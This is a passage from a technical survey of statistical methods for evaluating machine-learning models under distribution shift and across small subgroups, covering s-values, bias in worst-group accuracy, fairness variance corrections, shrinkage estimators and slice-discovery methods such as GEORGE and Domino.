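With n test cases and a bounded loss, the error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2) if k is at least 2, but only in proportion to n^(−1/k*) if k is smaller, apart from logarithmic factors. Duchi and Namkoong also prove that no estimator can converge faster on every distribution. Halving the error takes about 4 times as many cases at k = 2, 8 times as many at k = 1.5, and 64 times as many at k = 1.2.

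The slow rates come from rare events that the test set may not contain. If a model fails badly on one case in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of including no such failure. At k = 1.5, the worst reweighting can raise the failure's probability to roughly the cube root of 1/1,000, or a tenth, times a constant that depends on the radius. When the sample contains no failure, the estimate is wrong by about that much. The slow rates are guarantees for the least favourable distribution, and the usual n^(−1/2) rate can return on smoother problems.

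### Shifts in a stated mechanism

The parametric shifts of Thams and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, are defined by specifying explicitly what might change. In the laboratory-test example, only the log-odds of ordering a test change, by a number δ. Everything else stays the same: who is ill, how old they are, and what the results look like if a test takes place.

In one simulation, doctors tested 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. Adding 1 to the log-odds of testing raises these rates to 50% and 88%. The model's loss fell slightly when testing became a little more common, rose when testing became much more common, and rose faster when testing became rarer. A worst case over all distributions within a set distance of the test data does not separate these directions, so a developer could not have used it to learn which change in testing policy to worry about.

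The evaluator still has to estimate the loss under a shift from existing data. One method is to reweight the cases by the ratio of their new to their old probability. The ratios can become very large, which makes the estimate erratic. Thams and colleagues instead approximate the loss near the current distribution by a quadratic function of the shift:

loss under δ ≈ R + gδ + ½hδ²

When the log-odds of testing change by the same amount for every patient, the slope g is the covariance between the loss and having a test, averaged over groups of patients with the same age and disease status. If the model does worse on tested patients than on comparable untested ones, more testing raises its loss. With several shifts at once, g becomes a vector and h a matrix, and known algorithms can quickly find the worst combination within a limit on the overall size of δ.

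They tested the method on a classifier that predicts gender from photographs. A generative network trained on CelebA produced the faces, so the researchers could also generate the shifted population and check the predictions. The shift had 31 components, such as the probability of baldness among older women. Under the worst shift found with a size limit of 2, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. With a limit of 8, the drop was about 23 points. The largest changes in a typical worst shift were small enough to picture:

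| Attribute and group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Baldness, older women | 4.7% | 10.9% |
| Baldness, young men | 37.8% | 21.4% |
| Baldness, older men | 62.2% | 45.5% |
| Lipstick, young women | 92.4% | 86.8% |

This suggests that the classifier relied on baldness and lipstick. The shift was also unusually harmful for its size, as accuracy was higher under each of 400 random shifts of the same length.

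Searching with direct reweighting worked less well. The shifts it found lowered accuracy only to 88.9%, although it had estimated 82.1%. Thams and colleagues suspect that the search selected shifts whose harm the noisy estimate exaggerated. For the shifts found with the quadratic method, the predicted accuracy was 86.3% and the true accuracy was 87.4%.

A parametric family of shifts covers only changes in the listed mechanisms. It needs data on the attributes that change, and it cannot represent a change in what images look like when those attributes stay the same. Thams and colleagues warn that a low worst-case loss can create false confidence if the specified shifts omit important real changes.

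### The smallest shift that changes a conclusion

Instead of fixing a radius, an evaluator can ask how far the data would have to move before a conclusion fails. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, define such a measure for any statistical quantity θ, such as a regression slope or a treatment effect:

s = the largest value of exp(−D_KL(Q‖P)) over distributions Q with θ(Q) = 0

An s-value near 1 means that a tiny shift can bring the quantity to zero, so its sign might change. A value near 0 means that only an extreme shift can do so, and the value is exactly 0 if no shift can. Restricting the data to a part with share p is a KL shift of log(1/p), which corresponds to an s-value of exp(−log(1/p)) = p. An s-value of 0.6 therefore means that the smallest sufficient shift is as large as dropping 40% of the data. Based on their experience, Gupta and Rothenhäusler treat values above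 0.6 as a warning, but they note that the threshold should depend on how much change one expects.

When θ is the mean of some quantity V, the calculation reduces to a search over one number λ:

s = minimum over λ of E[e^(λV)]

The closest distribution with a mean of zero gives each case a weight proportional to e^(λV), at the best λ.

Setting V to the loss minus an acceptable limit adapts the measure to model evaluation. With the 0-1 loss and a limit of 20%, a model with an average error of 5% has an s-value of 0.87, and a model with 8% has 0.93. These values again depend only on average error. Gupta and Rothenhäusler also define directional s-values, which let only the distribution of a chosen variable change. If only the shares of the two groups can change, the model with 5% error in each group has an s-value of 0, because no mixture of the groups raises its average error to 20%. The model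 with errors of 3% and 43% has an s-value of 0.54, because its average error reaches 20% only when the small group grows from 5% to 42.5% of cases.

Their example is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets from 1973 with nearly identical regression lines, each with a slope of 0.5 and a p-value of 0.00217. The s-values of the four datasets are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0, in order. In the second dataset the points follow a curve that rises and then falls, so shifting the inputs to the right is enough to flatten the fitted line. The directional s-value for the inputs is therefore also 0.63 in that dataset, but it is 0 in the first, where the points scatter around a straight line.

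The s-value measures stability under reweighting, and the fourth dataset shows that a conclusion can be stable in this sense even when it depends on almost no data. Ten of the eleven points share the same input value, so the slope depends entirely on the eleventh. That point lies above all the others, so no reweighting can make the slope negative, and the s-value is 0, the best possible. But one new observation at the eleventh point's input value could make the slope negative.

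### When labels depend on inputs differently

Real shifts often change the relation between inputs and labels, but the attribute-based families above mostly hold it fixed. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied five tabular datasets from the US census and traffic records. They trained models on one place or period, tested them on another, and found 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. They attribute 80% of these drops mainly to changes in how the label depends on the inputs. In a more detailed count, such changes explain over half the drop in 87.2% of the pairs and over 60% in 70.2%.

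One method divides a drop in performance by reweighting both datasets to a common mix of inputs, concentrated where the two overlap. Any difference in loss that remains on this common mix must come from the labels. The rest of the drop comes from the change in inputs.

The relation between features and label might change because a relevant feature is missing. A model trained in California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 was right on 81.7% of Californians and 71.4% of people in Puerto Rico. The method attributed 89% of this gap to label dependence. When Liu and colleagues added a feature for English proficiency, accuracy in Puerto Rico rose to 79.7%, and the gap shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. They conjecture that missing features often cause such shifts in tabular data, whereas an image or a text usually contains most of the information needed to predict its label.

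If this is right, whether a change counts as a new relation or a new mix depends partly on which attributes are recorded. If language ability had been recorded, an evaluator in California could have seen how the model performs on people who speak little English. Without it, reweighting groups by age, education and occupation leaves the relation between those attributes and income as it is in California, so the resulting score misses the problem. A ball over single cases can represent the change, but under the 0-1 loss its worst-case score is only the average error in another form.

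The type of shift also affects how well average accuracy predicts accuracy on the shifted data. Across model configurations, a straight line relating accuracy in California to accuracy in Puerto Rico explained 19% of the variance. For an artificial shift from younger to older Californians, in which the relationship between features and labels did not change, a straight line explained 84%. The near-perfect linear relationships that Miller and colleagues found for images therefore do not hold for all tabular data.

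Training methods based on distance balls have not solved the problem of distribution shift. Liu and colleagues found that these methods' results were highly sensitive to configuration, and that a small validation set from the new location helped considerably. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), drawing on earlier work, describes methods based on chi-squared, KL and Wasserstein distances as ineffective against real tabular shifts.

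### Changes inside a group

Worst-group scores also assume that each group keeps the same makeup. Jo and colleagues tested what happens when it changes. In Waterbirds, they restricted the smallest group, waterbirds on land, to waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing. In CelebA, the blond men had no glasses in training and all wore glasses in testing. These are the worst-group accuracies of four existing methods that use group labels:

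| Method | Waterbirds, original | Waterbirds, altered | CelebA, original | CelebA, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 91.7% | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| LISA | 89.2% | 79.1% | 89.3% | 60.6% |
| DFR | 90.2% | 89.2% | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| PDE | 90.3% | 84.4% | 91.0% | 56.3% |

PDE's worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell the most, by 34.7 points, while its average accuracy barely changed (from 92.0% to 91.6%). PDE had the highest worst-group accuracy of the four on the original CelebA but the second lowest on the altered version, so an evaluator who chose it by the standard score would not have expected the fall.

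The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain. The results are means over three training runs, and PDE's altered CelebA score had a standard deviation of 11.2 points. The researchers also changed the training data, so part of the fall may come from training on a less varied group. Group DRO's apparent gain on Waterbirds comes from three landbird species mislabeled as waterbirds in the dataset. With corrected labels, its accuracy on the original data is 94.1%, so the altered group lowers it by about two points.

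Reweighting the altered training data could not have revealed these failures, because the data contain no seabirds on land and no blond men with glasses. Jo and colleagues therefore combine the two kinds of family, so that the groups can appear in any proportion and every case within a group can move by up to ε/√n_g, where n_g is the group's number of training cases. Small groups get a larger radius because their samples are less likely to represent them well. A network trained against this combined family had a worst-group accuracy of 72.1% on the altered CelebA. This was more than 11 points above the best of the four methods, but 18 points below the network's result on the original data.

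## Estimating group scores from small samples

Most of the worked examples so far treated each group's accuracy as known. In practice, an evaluator can only estimate it from the group's test cases, and there are often very few. For a group with true accuracy p and n independent test cases, the standard error of the observed accuracy (roughly, its typical distance from the true accuracy) is √(p(1 − p)/n). With a true accuracy of 80% and 50 test cases, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points.

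Each observed accuracy is unbiased, because over many test sets it would average 80%. The lowest of several observed accuracies is biased downwards.

### Why the lowest score is too low

Suppose a model is tested on 20 groups of 50 cases each, and its true accuracy is 80% in every group. By chance, the model will get more cases wrong in some groups than in others, and the expected score of the worst group is about 69%. Any particular group has only a 6% chance of scoring 70% or less, but there is a 71% chance that at least one of the 20 will.

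The bias occurs even when the groups' true accuracies differ. The lowest observed score is never higher than the observed score of the truly worst group, which on average equals that group's true accuracy. The average of the lowest observed score is therefore at most the true worst-group accuracy, and it is strictly lower whenever another group can score below the truly worst group by chance.

These are the expected lowest scores when every group has a true accuracy of 80%:

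| Number of groups | 50 cases each | 200 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 78% | 79% |
| 5 | 73% | 77% | 78% |
| 20 | 69% | 75% | 77% |
| 100 | 65% | 73% | 76% |

Quadrupling the size of the groups halves the bias in worst-group accuracy. The number of groups matters less, but it can still distort comparisons between attributes. If an evaluator splits 1,000 test cases into five age bands of 200, and then into 20 languages of 50, a model that is 80% accurate for every group would have an expected worst-group accuracy of 77% by age and 69% by language. The evaluator might then look for a language problem that does not exist.

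No fixed correction works, because the bias depends on the true scores. If one of the 20 groups had a true accuracy of 60%, it would usually score lowest, and the expected minimum would be within one percentage point of 60%.

Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Stylized Meta-Album*, using images with many groups. They used software to redraw photographs of 20 classes of object in 20 styles taken from other pictures, which gives 400 groups per dataset. In their experiments with up to 144 groups, worst-group accuracy on the smaller datasets fell to nearly zero as the number of groups grew, while average accuracy stayed relatively high.

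They explain the fall by treating the accuracies of m groups as independent draws with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and give the expected minimum as μ − σ√(2 log m). For normally distributed scores, this approximation is accurate only when m is very large. With 20 groups of 50, it gives 66%, which is three points too low. σ also includes real differences between groups. Adding groups makes it more likely that one of them is truly hard, and the part of the fall that this causes is not estimation error.

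Mussard and colleagues propose averaging the accuracy of the M worst groups, which they call top-M worst-group accuracy. This average is still biased downward. In the 20-group example, the mean of the worst three groups has an expected value of 71.5%, against a true value of 80%. The main benefit is stability, since a group that scores low by chance has only a third of the influence. When they used the average to choose training settings for datasets with 64 groups, the final worst-group accuracy was higher on five of six datasets than when they chose by the single worst group. With 16 groups, it was higher on only three of the six.

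Repeating the evaluation does not remove the bias if one takes the minimum in each repetition before averaging. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) does this, averaging the worst group's score over 5,000 combinations of data split and random seed. It warns that the result is not the same as the worst of the groups' average scores. In the 20-group example, with a fresh test set each time, averaging the minimums would give 69% however many repetitions one ran, while taking the minimum of the groups' averages would approach 80%.

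Repeated splits of one dataset also overlap, so 100 of them give much less information than 100 separate test sets. The same paper uses a standard correction that replaces the factor 1/100 in the variance of the mean with 1/100 plus the ratio of test to training cases. If each split trains on 80% of the data and tests on 20%, the interval becomes about five times as wide.

One way to remove the bias is to find the worst group on half the test data and score it on the other half. Cross-fitting splits the data in a similar way to estimate the tail average. The second score is unbiased for the selected group, but that group may not actually be the worst, and both the selection and the score are noisier because each uses only half the data.

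### Measures of the spread between groups

The same noise inflates measures of disparity. In the example of 20 equal groups, the expected gap between the best and worst observed scores is about 21 points. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six such measures: the difference between the best and worst groups, the ratio between them, the largest deviation from the mean, the mean absolute deviation, the variance, and the generalised entropy index (from research on economic inequality). In simulations with 5,000 people split evenly into five to 150 groups, all six were too high on average, and the bias grew with the number of groups.

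An evaluator who mistakes sampling noise for a real gap between groups may retrain the model to close that gap and make it less accurate for everyone.

For the variance, the bias has a simple form. If σ_k is the standard error of group k's score and there are K groups, then

expected observed variance = true variance + (σ_1² + … + σ_K²)/K

In the 20-group example, the true variance is zero but the expected observed variance is 0.0032, or a standard deviation of 5.7 points. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of the sampling variance from the observed variance, a correction William Cochran introduced in 1954. They set negative results to zero, which brings back a little upward bias when the true variance is small.

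It is harder to put an interval around the corrected variance. The usual tool is the bootstrap: draw a new sample of the same size from each group's cases, with replacement, recompute the statistic, and repeat this hundreds of times. The middle 95% of the results serve as the interval. But a resampled accuracy differs from the true accuracy for two reasons. The original sample missed the truth by some amount, and the resample misses the original sample by about as much again. For a group with true accuracy μ and n cases, the variance of the resampled accuracy is

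2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²

or nearly twice the original sampling variance. Subtracting the ordinary correction leaves about half the noise in place. Lum and colleagues' "double-corrected" estimator subtracts the larger amount from every bootstrap result.

They tested it with 5,000 people in 100 groups. The groups had either 50 members each or between 10 and 90, and the true accuracies were either all 80% or spread evenly from 10% to 90%. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true variance over 1,000 runs:

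| Group sizes | True accuracies | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

In the last two rows, the true standard deviation between groups is about 23 points, far more than the sampling noise, but the uncorrected intervals still did not contain the true value at least 84% of the time.

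Lum and colleagues then applied the method to the Adult data, 48,842 records from the 1994 US census. They trained boosted decision trees on 70% of the records to predict who earned more than $50,000. The trees were 87.3% accurate on the rest. The test data had five racial groups and eight age bands. American Indian and Eskimo people made up 0.9% of the test cases, and people over 85 made up 0.1%, or about 15 cases. For the true positive rate (the share of high earners the model identified), the uncorrected intervals suggested clear disparities by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero for both.

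The uncorrected result looked significant because the interval for an observed variance nearly always excludes zero, since the variance is zero only if every group has exactly the same score. The corrected result does not show that the model treats the groups equally, because the sample has only 15 people over 85 and very few of them are high earners.

The correction also fails for the smallest groups. It estimates the noise from y(1 − y)/n, where y is the observed accuracy and n is the group size. In a group of one, y is either 0 or 1, so the estimated noise is zero even though the score is almost entirely due to chance. Many combinations of race and age band in the Adult data have only one member.

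All of this assumes that the individual group scores are unbiased, but some common scores are biased. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) point out that the expected calibration error, a popular measure of how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, depends strongly on sample size. Two groups for which a model is equally well calibrated can get different scores just because one is smaller. Their software toolbox for medical imaging, *meval*, includes a version of the measure that corrects for this.

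### Intervals and tests for single groups

The textbook 95% interval for an accuracy, the observed value plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for small groups. If a model is right on all 20 cases in a group, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval contains only 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every possible true accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from that true accuracy. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. For 35 out of 50, it runs from 56% to 81%.

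The toolbox by Sutariya and Petersen uses Wilson intervals for accuracy and similar ratios, and a separate small-sample method for the AUC in groups of up to 50. These intervals assume independent cases, so they understate the uncertainty when several of a group's X-rays come from the same patient. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) tests whether a model gives positive predictions at equal rates across groups, using a normal approximation for large groups and a Bayesian calculation for small ones.

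When there are many groups, computing a correct interval for each one does not prevent false alarms. In the example with 20 groups at 80%, a group with 34 or fewer correct answers out of 50 has a Wilson interval entirely below 80%. The chance that at least one group scores this low is about 46%, so an evaluator who checks whether the lowest group's interval excludes the average will raise a false alarm almost half the time.

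The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted overall false alarm rate by the number of tests. For 20 groups and an overall rate of 5%, each test needs a p-value of at most 0.25%. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, suggest the correction only for groups that do not overlap, but it also keeps the overall rate within the limit for overlapping groups, though it may then be stricter than necessary. Holm's method controls the overall rate equally well and detects at least as much. It compares the smallest p-value with the threshold for 20 tests, the next with the threshold for 19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

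Running fewer tests allows a milder correction for multiple comparisons. Comparing every pair of 20 groups takes 190 tests, so Sutariya and Petersen compare each group with a single reference group. They shuffle the group labels many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce, then use Holm's method to correct for the number of tests. Their reference group has the opposite value of every attribute, so they would compare women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. A significant difference might therefore come from age alone rather than from the combination of age and sex.

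They tried the toolbox on two models. The skin lesion model's accuracy differed significantly between subgroups, apparently because malignant lesions were more common in some than in others, but no difference in AUC was significant. The chest X-ray model wrongly labeled patients who had a finding as "no finding" more often in some racial groups than in others, again without a significant difference in AUC. The groups' ROC curves were similar, but the same decision threshold put the groups at different points along them.

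### How many cases a group needs

The binomial standard error also gives the number of cases needed to detect a deficit. Suppose a model's accuracy is 80% elsewhere, known from plenty of data, and 70% in the group of interest. For a one-sided test, the required number is about

n = [ (z_α √(p_0(1 − p_0)) + z_β √(p_1(1 − p_1))) / (p_0 − p_1) ]²

where p_0 is 0.8, p_1 is 0.7, and the two z values set the error rates. With a 5% false alarm rate (z_α = 1.64) and an 80% chance of detecting the deficit (z_β = 0.84), this gives 109 cases. If the group is one of 20 under test, the Bonferroni correction raises z_α to 2.81 and the requirement to 228. With 100 groups it is 290. If the evaluator must compare two groups of equal size, with neither accuracy known, a single test needs about 230 cases in each.

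Smaller deficits take many more cases to detect. A five-point deficit in a single group takes about 420 cases, nearly four times as many as a ten-point deficit.

Groups of 50 are too small to detect the ten-point deficit reliably. A single test would detect it about 43% of the time. Correcting for 20 tests keeps false positives rare, but the group would then have to score about 60% or lower to count as significantly worse, and the chance of detection would drop to about 8%.

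The number needed is a count of group members, so a rare group requires either a very large random sample or oversampling. If a group makes up 1% of users, a random test set needs about 22,800 cases to contain 228 of its members. Sutariya and Petersen built a chest X-ray test set of 1,757 images by sampling up to 35 positive cases for each of 11 labels in each of five racial groups. This made the groups comparable, but with 35 cases, a sensitivity of 80% still has a standard error of almost seven percentage points.

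### Pooling information across groups

When more data are not available, an evaluator can borrow information from other groups. The basic method is shrinkage, which moves each group's observed score towards the overall mean, and moves noisier scores further. In the simplest version, the weight on the group's own score is

τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true scores between groups and σ is that of the outcome for single cases. Suppose τ is 5 points, σ is 40 points (its value at an accuracy of 80%) and the overall mean is 80%. A group whose true accuracy is 60% would then get these estimates on average:

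| Cases in the group | Weight on its own score | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 77% |
| 50 | 44% | 71% |
| 400 | 86% | 63% |

For a typical group of ten, shrinkage cuts the error of the estimate from about 13 points to under 5. But a group of ten that is really 20 points below average would appear to be only three points below. Shrinkage works best when no group is failing badly, because it assumes that large deviations are rare.

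Structured regression makes a more refined assumption. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) predicts each group's score from its attributes, such as race, age and gender, and from averages of other features, such as the number of recent hospital visits. The model also includes a separate term for every group, and a penalty, set by cross-validation, pushes most terms to zero. With no penalty, the group terms make the estimates equal the raw scores, and with a very large penalty every group gets the same estimate.

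They tested the method on hospital records of patients with diabetes, using a model that predicted which patients would return within 30 days. They treated the model's group scores on 73,988 admissions as the true values. They then repeatedly drew test sets of 5,000 from these admissions and split each set into 32 groups by race, age and gender. One test set had 620 women over 80 but only six Hispanic women over 80, and nearly half its groups had fewer than 25 members. Structured regression was substantially more accurate than the raw scores, especially in groups of 25 or fewer, though simpler shrinkage methods did about as well overall.

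Penalised estimates are biased by design, so ordinary intervals around them are too narrow. Herlihy and colleagues use a special bootstrap, which gave intervals up to 20% narrower than the standard ones with about the right coverage. Model-based metrics, another pooling method in the comparison, gave the narrowest intervals, but these missed the true value too often. These coverage figures are averages over all groups, so they could hide poor coverage in the few groups that differ most from the rest.

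The danger is greatest when a group does much worse than its separate attributes would suggest. In the 2017 audit of face classifiers described earlier, Face++ had error rates of 0.8% for lighter men, 6.0% for lighter women and 0.7% for darker men. Its error rate for darker women was 34.5%, whereas adding the separate effects of gender and skin type would give 5.9%. The audit included enough darker women to measure this directly, but with only a few, a regression would probably have given an estimate much closer to 5.9%.

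Herlihy and colleagues suggest testing whether combined effects improve the fit, but such a test needs data too. In the diabetes study, they detected no variation in the false negative rate between groups. They conclude that the samples were too small to settle the question and caution against inferring that the groups fared equally.

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) builds the same structure into a prior distribution. It assumes that each group's true score is the sum of an effect shared by all groups, an effect for each attribute, and effects for combinations of attributes, all normally distributed. It also assumes that the observed scores have normal errors with variance σ²/n, with the same σ for every group. It estimates how large each kind of effect is likely to be by minimising Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which estimates an estimator's average squared error without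 needing the true scores.

On the diabetes data and on income predictions from the language model Llama 3 70B, SureMap was more accurate than the raw scores, simple shrinkage and structured regression, with the largest gains for groups with little data. On speech recognition it was about as accurate as simple shrinkage. The method can also use data from other organisations that use the same model, since it needs only their group averages and counts. For an income model trained in California and tested in 50 other US states and territories, using this shared data roughly halved the typical error and improved the estimates in all but two places.

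Khodak and colleagues warn that their estimates are biased towards less disparity, which could make a model look fairer than it is. They also left groups with fewer than 40 cases in the full data out of the comparison, so it doesn't show how well the method works for the smallest groups, where it is most needed. SureMap minimises average error across groups, so its estimate for one group can be far off even when the average error is low.

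Simulations can also exaggerate the benefits of pooling. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of estimates for educational tests, found that heavy shrinkage looked accurate for groups of three or fewer students largely because the simulation had set their true means close to the overall mean. Heavy shrinkage could have looked inaccurate if one of those groups had been given a true mean far below the overall mean.

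Researchers are now applying these methods to language models, where grading answers is expensive. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) draws on small area estimation, which survey statisticians developed for samples that are large overall but small in each district. The standard small area model, from 1979, shrinks each district's estimate towards the value predicted by a regression on the district's characteristics, and shrinks the least precise estimates most.

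### Synthetic test cases

Another approach is to generate extra test cases. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) trained a generative network on the real test set, used it to create many artificial members of a small group, and scored the predictive model on those. On five medical and financial datasets, they compared the estimates with the model's accuracy on a much larger set of real data. For groups defined by two attributes, the estimates were off by an average of 11.9 points, compared with 20.3 when only the real test cases were used.

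This is a large improvement, but an error of 12 points would still exceed a ten-point deficit. The generator also fills gaps in the small group's data with patterns learned from the whole dataset, not with new observations. This is a form of pooling, and its assumptions are harder to inspect than those of a regression. If income depends on education differently in a small group, a generator trained on few of its members may reproduce the majority's pattern, and the predictive model will appear to work well on the artificial cases.

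Van Breugel and colleagues estimate uncertainty by training several generators and measuring how much the resulting accuracy estimates differ. With five or ten generators, the intervals contained the true accuracy more often than bootstrap intervals did, and were narrower. But the method can't detect an error that all the generators share, and van Breugel and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when a group has only a handful of real cases.

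### Dropping small groups or reporting them

Evaluators often leave out groups below a minimum size or merge them into an "other" group. Both practices make the worst-group score more stable, but leaving groups out removes people from the evaluation, and merging can combine groups that have little in common. In the diabetes data, a minimum of 25 cases per group would exclude almost half of the 32 groups.

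A well-known fairness criterion by Michael Kearns and colleagues gives small groups less weight by multiplying each group's deviation from the average by the group's share of the data. Himmelreich and colleagues criticise this criterion. With a tolerance of 0.01, a model could pass while being wrong on every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the data. Collecting more data on that group could make the same model fail.

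Himmelreich and colleagues prefer to ask whether every group meets a set standard of accuracy, and they describe two ways to treat uncertainty. Their "optimist" accepts a model unless the data show that some group falls short, while their "pessimist" accepts it only if the data show that every group meets the standard. For a group with 35 correct answers out of 50, the paper's 90% interval for accuracy runs from 59% to 81%. If the standard is 75%, the optimist would accept the model and the pessimist would not.

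The optimist's rule gives developers a reason not to collect more data, because it rarely rejects a model over a poorly measured group. On 18 public datasets, Himmelreich and colleagues found that keeping more of the deciding group's data tended to raise the scores anyway, because the models' accuracy in that group also rose. The pessimist's rule rewards data collection directly, but it can reject a good model because one group is small. Both rules need a better interval than the textbook one they use, which has zero width for a group of one. A single mistake in such a group counts as proof of 0% accuracy, so even the optimist's rule would reject the model.

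The best compromise is probably to set a minimum group size in advance for the headline worst-group score, and to list every smaller group separately with its number of cases and a Wilson interval. If the model were right for five of the six Hispanic women over 80, the interval would run from 44% to 97%. That is too wide to support any conclusion about the model, but listing the group still lets the evaluator see where to collect more data.

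## Finding failing groups that nobody has labelled

A worst-group score can reveal failures only in groups that the evaluator has listed. The pneumothorax model described earlier did badly on patients without a chest drain, but the test data had no drain labels until a radiologist added them. Listing more groups soon becomes impractical. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, an evaluator can define about 3.5 billion groups by requiring a yes, requiring a no or ignoring each attribute. Photographs and free text often come with no attributes.

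The worst-subpopulation score of Li and colleagues covers combinations of attributes, but it is a single number, and the cases behind it may share no describable trait. A developer who wants to fix a model or warn its users needs to know which cases fail. Researchers have developed automatic searches for groups where a model fails, some over combinations of recorded attributes and some over images and text without attributes.

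### Auditing combinations of attributes

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the example of a population in which race (black or white) and gender (male or female) are independent and evenly split. A classifier accepts all the black men and white women and rejects all the black women and white men. It therefore accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so a check on either attribute alone shows no disparity.

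An auditor cannot require good results on every possible subset, because any imperfect model is wrong on 100% of the cases it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore have the auditor choose a class of groups with some structure, such as all combinations of attribute values, or all groups that a weighted sum of attributes and a cut-off can define. The size of the violation in a group g is

α(g) × β(g)

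where α(g) is the group's share of the population and β(g) is the gap between the group's acceptance rate and the overall rate. The model passes if no group in the class exceeds a set tolerance. In the example, each combination of race and gender has a share of 0.25 and a gap of 0.5, so the violation is 0.125. To audit false positive rates instead, the auditor applies the same formula with two changes: β(g) becomes the gap in false positive rates, and α(g) counts only group members whose true label is negative.

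When groups are weighted by size, the number of cases needed for a given precision grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, d, even though there are 2^d groups. Himmelreich and colleagues object to this weighting because a model can pass while failing a small group completely.

### Auditing as a learning problem

Even with enough data, checking billions of groups one by one would take too long. Kearns and colleagues prove that searching for a fairness violation is equivalent to learning to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes.

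Suppose a classifier accepts half of all applicants but 80% of a group that makes up a fifth of them. It then accepts 42.5% of everyone else. Guessing "accepted" for group members and "rejected" for everyone else is right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the same answer. This 12-point improvement is twice the violation, which is the group's share of applicants times the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate, or 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Any group with a large violation gives a rule that beats a constant guess, and any such rule identifies a group with a violation. An auditor interested in errors rather than acceptances can do the same by predicting where the model will be wrong.

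Under standard assumptions about computation, no algorithm can do this kind of learning, or the equivalent audit, in a reasonable time on every dataset, even for simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes. But the equivalence holds for each data distribution separately, so if a common method such as logistic regression can learn to predict the decisions on a particular dataset, it can also find the violations there. Kearns and colleagues used fast regressions to audit classifiers on data about US communities and crime, over all groups that a weighted sum of 18 protected attributes could define. Standard training produced violations in such groups, and their training algorithm removed most of the disparity while keeping the classifier useful.

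An auditor can easily check a violating group once a regression has found it. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, since the regression may have missed a violating group.

### Clustering the model's own features

For images and text, researchers use slice discovery. A neural network first converts each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar cases. An algorithm then clusters the cases into groups called slices, usually taking the model's errors into account. Next, a person or another model describes what the cases in each slice have in common. Finally, the evaluator tests the model on new cases that fit the description, though many studies skip this step.

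GEORGE, a method from 2020, takes its embeddings from the model under test. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, explain why this can work. If two types of case had identical features in the model's last layer, the model would treat them identically and be equally accurate on both. So if accuracy differs between two types within a class, the features must separate them to some degree. GEORGE compresses these features to a few dimensions and clusters each class separately. It chooses the number of clusters automatically, then splits the clusters further to find small groups, because standard clustering often missed the rare groups that mattered most.

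Sohoni and colleagues trained models in the standard way and compared their accuracy in the worst cluster with their accuracy in the worst true group. For the digits dataset in the table, the task is to predict whether a handwritten digit is below five, and 95% of the eights are missing from the data.

| Dataset | Average accuracy | Worst cluster | Worst true group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
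| CelebA (blond hair) | 95.7% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| Digits with few eights | 98.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% |

Worst-cluster accuracy was a much better indicator of the failure than average accuracy, but on Waterbirds and CelebA it was still 13 to 16 points too high because the clusters mixed the failing group with easier cases. On Waterbirds, one cluster contained about 91% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only about 19% of that cluster. On CelebA, replacing the model's own features with those of a large pretrained network produced a cluster in which about 93% of the images were blond men, up from 14%. Worst-cluster accuracy then fell to 33.9%, six points below the true worst-group accuracy.

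GEORGE also found a group that the researchers had not specified. In a set of skin lesion photographs, 48% of the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to recognise. The model's AUC was 0.957 overall and 0.922 without the patch images. In 70% of runs, GEORGE split the remaining benign images and isolated a cluster in which at least 77% had needed a biopsy for diagnosis, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The AUC was 0.875 on benign lesions that needed a biopsy. A clinic that set its decision threshold from the overall results would therefore get lower sensitivity than intended on these difficult cases.

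### Adding errors and descriptions

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, take embeddings from networks such as CLIP, which place images and text in the same space. Domino then fits a mixture model, which assumes that each case comes from one of several slices. The probability of a case under a given slice is proportional to

P(slice) × P(embedding | slice) × P(label | slice)^γ × P(prediction | slice)^γ

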